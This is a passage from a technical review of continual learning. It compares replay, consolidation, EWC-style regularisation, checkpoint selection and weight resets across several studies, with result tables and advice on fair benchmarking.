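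2. **Supply data from outside the learner's own behaviour.** These could be demonstrations, another agent's experience or, for a language model that fails every attempt, correct answers. If the copy now improves, it could still learn but was not collecting what it needed, like the agent that always took the same route. The remedy is then exploration or replay of rare successes. If it does not improve, the trouble lies in its weights, or the task is too hard for this kind of network.

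3. **Train a fresh network on the same data.** Use the same design, number of updates and data, including the outside data from the second test. If the fresh network also fails, a reset is unlikely to help, and the data, the design or the training settings need to change. If it succeeds, as Nikishin and colleagues' new agent did, the old weights are at fault. They may have lost plasticity or be at a local optimum, and training the old network on an unrelated task can tell these apart.

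An old network that outperforms a fresh one may still have lost some plasticity, because its earlier knowledge helps it learn the new task. On CIFAR-100, the continuing network outperformed the fresh one until 40 classes. Han and colleagues' language model kept outperforming a fully reset one, even though longer early training had made it worse at learning the new text. Comparing a network with its own earlier checkpoints on a new task, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese, can reveal a decline that doesn't show up in a comparison with a fresh network.

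## How the methods compare in direct tests

Several recent studies have run competing methods on the same tasks, since a penalty method tested on handwritten digits cannot be ranked against a reset method tested on simulated robots. Replay usually performs best, although some of its advantage depends on settings that have little to do with replay.

### A robot that learns from its difficult moments

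*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) compared several ways to further train a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model already performed ten simulated tasks, five of them badly. On those five, a second model flagged moments when the robot probably needed help, and an expert demonstrated how to finish the task from the first flagged moment in each attempt. Karli and Fitzgerald trained the robot model on these demonstrations with each method and tested each checkpoint in 500 trials, 50 per task.

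| Training | Five collected tasks | Five retained tasks | All ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 32.0% | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| New data only, normal learning rate | 0.4% | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| New data only, low learning rate | 34.4% | 91.2% | 62.8% |
| New data only, low learning rate and EWC | 32.0% | 90.8% | 61.4% |
| New data and all old data | 49.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% |
| New data and old data for the ten tasks | 47.2% | 90.0% | 68.6% |
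| New data and old data for the collected tasks | 42.8% | 83.6% | 63.2% |

Training on the new data alone at the normal learning rate ruined performance even on the tasks the data came from, probably because the demonstrations began partway through a task. Lowering the rate to a thousandth of its normal peak prevented this, mostly because the model then learned very little. It succeeded on those tasks six more times in 250 trials than the starting model, a difference within sampling error. EWC produced no additional successes over the starting model, but these runs used the same low rate, so they do not show what EWC's penalty would do at a rate that allows learning.

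Replay's lead may also come from how the data was scaled. The training software rescales the robot's measurements and movements using averages from the data. Karli and Fitzgerald kept the original scaling when training on new data alone but recomputed it for replay. When they ran full replay with the original scaling, the model succeeded in 34.4% of trials on the collected tasks and 61.6% overall, about the same as with the low learning rate. Replay still prevented the collapse to 28.4%, but the extra learning appeared only with the new scaling. *RECALL* is therefore good evidence that replay protects old abilities, but much weaker evidence that it learns better than EWC.

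The choice of old data also mattered. Replaying only the collected tasks let success on the retained tasks fall to 83.6%, and adding EWC did not reliably fix this. All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because the checkpoint was chosen for having the highest overall success on the same 500 trials used to measure them.

EWC did better in a test on language models. *From Weights to Features* (2026) reports that EWC and synaptic intelligence reduced forgetting by about two thirds and let the model learn new tasks almost as well as unprotected training did. A replay method that stored the model's internal activations reduced forgetting further, with a backward transfer of −1.2 points compared with −6.0 for EWC. The replay method needed 1.4 GB of storage per task, while EWC's anchor took up 6.5 GB.

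### When stored examples are plentiful

Most tests of replay allow only a small buffer. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue that this saves storage when computing is the greater expense. At the prices they cite, storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month, while a machine with eight large processors costs over $30 an hour. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes and varied how many of the 500 training examples per class were stored.

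| Method | 20 per class | 200 per class | 400 per class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary replay | 48.6% | 71.6% | 75.7% |
| WA, which corrects a bias towards new classes | 61.3% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| FOSTER, which enlarges the network | 66.2% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| Weight averaging with selective resets | 52.2% | 74.5% | 77.7% |
| Fresh network trained on new and stored data | 46.2% | 70.0% | 78.9% |

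With 20 examples per class, the elaborate methods beat ordinary replay by 13 to 18 points. With 200, FOSTER beat replay by only two points and took four to five times as long to train, while WA did no better than replay.

As the buffer grew, the networks forgot less but also scored lower on each new task, because the new task made up a smaller share of each training batch. If training samples from all the available data and every old example is still stored, only a tenth of the examples come from the tenth task. The old examples contribute almost no gradient at first, as in the stability gap, so the average gradient is roughly a tenth of the new task's own, and the weights change correspondingly less.

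Accuracy on the newest classes exaggerates this loss of plasticity, because a small buffer biases the network towards those classes and so raises its score on them. Two other results are more convincing evidence of the loss. With all the old data available, networks whose weights were reset before each task fitted the training data better than networks that continued from their old weights. Networks with reset weights also overtook ordinary replay as more examples were stored, going from 1.6 points behind with 200 examples per class to 3.2 points ahead with 400. Giving the new task a fixed share of every batch would be a simpler remedy, but Cho and colleagues argue that it would increase forgetting.

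Their own method, Weight Space Consolidation, adds two operations to replay. After a few passes over the new task, it scores each weight by

$$S = |m|\,v$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $v$ a running average of the squared gradient. The top 20% keep their new values, and every other weight moves halfway back to its value before the task:

$$\theta \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + \theta_{prev})$$

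A low-scoring weight that had moved from 0.2 to 0.6 would return to 0.4. For the rest of the task, the method keeps a running average of all the weights, and it starts the next task from that average.

The averaging seems to matter more than the resets. In a separate set of runs with 200 examples per class, the full method scored 73.6%, compared with 72.3% without resets and 70.8% without averaging. Resets alone therefore did no better than ordinary replay. The full method scored 74.5% in the main comparison, so a difference of one point between sets of runs means little.

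Cho and colleagues also trained a language model on eight tasks in sequence. With 60% of the old data stored, their method averaged 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for ordinary replay and 0.45 for the best methods that merge a separate model for each task. Their method took 466 minutes, and replay took 395. With only 20% of the data stored, their method scored 0.38, below the 0.40 scored by a plain running average of the weights.

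### Periodic consolidation against monthly replay

A slow store can save computing time because it needs updating less often. In *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, Choi (2026) had a one-billion-parameter language model learn up to 200 changed facts from Wikidata every month for 24 months. One version trained a low-rank adapter each month on all the changes so far. The other trained a large, slow adapter on the whole history every six months and used a small, fast one for the months in between.

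Monthly replay processes $1 + 2 + \dots + 24 = 300$ months' worth of facts. The slow adapter processes $6 + 12 + 18 + 24 = 60$ and the fast one about 24, for a total of 84. From these counts we would expect a 3.6-fold reduction in processing, and Choi measured a 3.5-fold reduction. Both designs have to keep the old data.

Which method scored higher depended on the size of the replay adapter. With rank 8, a common choice, replay averaged 84.6% on the facts learned so far, compared with 88.5% for consolidation. With rank 72, the combined rank of the two consolidation adapters, replay averaged 97.9%. It also did better on facts that had not changed, with 68.2% against 64.6%. The ranking reversed in the same way with a model from another family.

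The results also depended on the month of the test. Consolidation was 4.9 points behind rank-8 replay in month 23 but 13.1 points ahead in month 24, just after the slow adapter's last update. It roughly tied with rank-72 replay in the final month, although replay had led by an average of nine points over the two years.

Consolidation can still protect memories. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) describes a method that stores which directions of weight change mattered for each task, adding each task to this memory during a "sleep" phase. When the researchers blocked this phase for the third task only, accuracy on that task was 38.7% after the network learned the fourth, compared with 70.7% normally. Accuracy on older tasks fell by only 2.5 points.

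### Which weights are free to change

Many developers freeze part of a network and train the rest. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) tested whether this changes which method looks best. They compared five methods, including EWC, synaptic intelligence and Learning without Forgetting, on five image datasets with 11 task orders each. Their network had eight blocks of layers, and they trained either all eight or only the last one, two, three or six.

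They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs of methods that the rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five methods form ten pairs. The average $\tau$ ranged from 0.49 on one dataset to 0.79 on another, so changing the trained depth typically reversed one to three of the ten pairs. Rankings differed most between the shallowest and the deepest training.

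Some of these reversals may come from the experimental settings. Iordache and colleagues used the same penalty strengths at every depth, although a strength that suits one block may not suit eight. The frozen blocks also held random weights, whereas developers normally freeze layers that have already learned something useful. Some pairs would change order by chance even at a fixed depth, and repeated runs with the same task order and depth would show how many.

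### Replay and consolidation switched on and off

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested replay and consolidation separately and together, but it uses "consolidation" in an unusual sense. Its models come as 4-bit files, which store each weight as one of 16 levels times a scale shared by a block of weights. The method keeps each weight within the range of values that round to its original level, so rounding the trained model gives back the original file exactly. The new knowledge is stored in a separate file. Each task starts with the weights left by the previous one, usually with less room to change them.

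Consolidation here means rounding the trained model to a new 4-bit file with new scales. For example, if a weight can move between 0.35 and 0.45 and has reached 0.44, it can rise by only 0.01 more. If the new file has a level at 0.43, the weight moves there and again has room on both sides, but it loses 0.01 of the change made in training. Unlike the usual kind of consolidation, which makes weights harder to change, this version makes them easier to change, but the rounding may erase some knowledge.

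Liu and colleagues taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model six sets of 500 facts. When they tested replay, they drew half of the task-specific training material for each later set from earlier sets. When they tested consolidation, they wrote a new file after the second and fourth sets.

| Condition | Recall of all facts at the end | Share of first set's recall kept | Learning on sixth set relative to first |
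|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 12.6% | 19% | 33% |
| Consolidation only | 14.6% | 17% | 45% |
| Replay only | 31.0% | 85% | 34% |
| Both | 35.3% | 85% | 53% |

Replay made final recall about 2.4 times as high, with or without consolidation. The best result was still far below the 61.2% of a model trained on all 3,000 facts at once.

The effect of consolidation is much less certain. The runs without it started from a 4-bit file the researchers made, and the runs with it started from a published one. In another run, which used the published file and neither method, learning on the sixth set was 53% of that on the first, better than the 45% with consolidation alone. The apparent gain in plasticity may therefore come from the starting file. Each condition also had only one run.

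Larger models showed the same decline in learning. In two runs that used both methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, recall of every earlier set stayed at or above 93% of its original level, but the model learned only about half as much from the sixth set as from the first.

### Saved models as teachers

A checkpoint can also supply training targets. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on five subjects in turn, using a different expert model as the teacher for each. Without protection against forgetting, the model scored 6.2 points lower than one that learned from all five experts together. Replaying old prompts with only the previous checkpoint as teacher closed 5.8 points of this gap. A final round of training with every stored checkpoint as a teacher closed 5.9 points, so using only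 the previous checkpoint worked almost as well.

That result required a fixed amount of replay for each old subject. When the old subjects shared a fixed total instead, replay closed only 3.8 points of the gap. Replaying a fixed amount per subject requires a lot of compute over a long sequence, because the total number of replay steps grows with the square of the number of stages. It also lowered the score on the newest subject.

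### The five methods side by side

None of these studies tests all five methods, so the table below combines their results with evidence from more specialised tests. Chua and colleagues found that consolidation and EWC outperformed resets when change was gradual. Fast-Slow Training, the method of Tiwari and colleagues, left a model able to learn a second task. In the snapshot tests on small networks, stopping at an early checkpoint avoided later collapses but also missed later gains.

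Cells marked "M" rest on measurement, and those marked "A" rest on argument. The second column is unmarked because its entries follow from each method's design.

| Method | What is stored | Protection from collapse | Ability to leave a poor solution | Cost | Does worst when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | One or more slow copies of the weights, or a record of what to protect | Good for tasks already consolidated (M) | Slow, because the anchor follows the learner with a delay (A) | Extra memory, but 3.5 times less computing than monthly replay in one test (M) | Errors last long enough for the slow store to absorb them (M) |
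| Regularisation | Old weights and their importance, or an old model's outputs | From little to about two thirds less forgetting, depending on the test (M) | Poor if the anchor is fixed and the new task needs the same weights (A) | Little extra computing per step; 6.5 GB of storage in one test (M) | The new solution lies far from the old one (M) |
| Replay | Old examples, or a model that generates them | Good by the end of training, often with a temporary drop (M) | Better than with a fixed anchor, though local optima remain (A) | More examples to process, and storage for them (M) | The stored examples omit an ability worth keeping (M) |
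| Checkpoint selection | Saved copies of the weights | Complete for the copy in use, none for the training run (A) | Unchanged if training continues; poor if it keeps returning to one copy (A) | Storage and repeated testing (A) | The tests omit an ability that matters (M) |
| Resets | Nothing, or initial or saved weights | Returning to good weights stops a slow collapse, while random resets cause a brief one (M) | Good if the weights are at fault and old data remain available (M) | Relearning after each reset (M) | The learner has lost its old data (M) |

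### What a fair comparison needs

Each method needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials and on data not used in the final test. For a penalty method, the search must cover both the penalty's strength and the learning rate, since *RECALL* shows that a very low learning rate can hide the penalty's effect. The search must be repeated if a different set of weights is trained. All methods should also start from the same weights and scale their data in the same way.

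Each training step takes more computing with replay, which adds old examples to every batch, so a comparison should fix total computing time instead of the number of steps. That total should include time spent calculating importance values or testing checkpoints. The methods should also get equal memory. EWC's anchor and importance values take 4 MB for a network of 500,000 weights at four bytes per number. The same space holds about 1,300 uncompressed CIFAR-100 images, or 13 per class, so comparing EWC with replay limited to one image per class would favour EWC. The number of trainable weights should also match, or vary over a range chosen in advance, as in Choi's test.

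Researchers should measure performance on old and new tasks throughout training, at times that do not coincide with a method's own schedule. They should report the average over the whole run and the largest drop alongside the final score. They also need several runs with different random seeds and task orders to distinguish real differences between methods from chance.

The last requirement is the matched fresh network described in the previous section. As storage grew from 200 to 400 examples per class, Cho and colleagues' fresh network improved faster than their replay network, which showed that the old weights had become a disadvantage. Without that comparison, the replay network would seem to improve steadily. A second fresh network, trained on all the data at once, shows how much each method could still improve.
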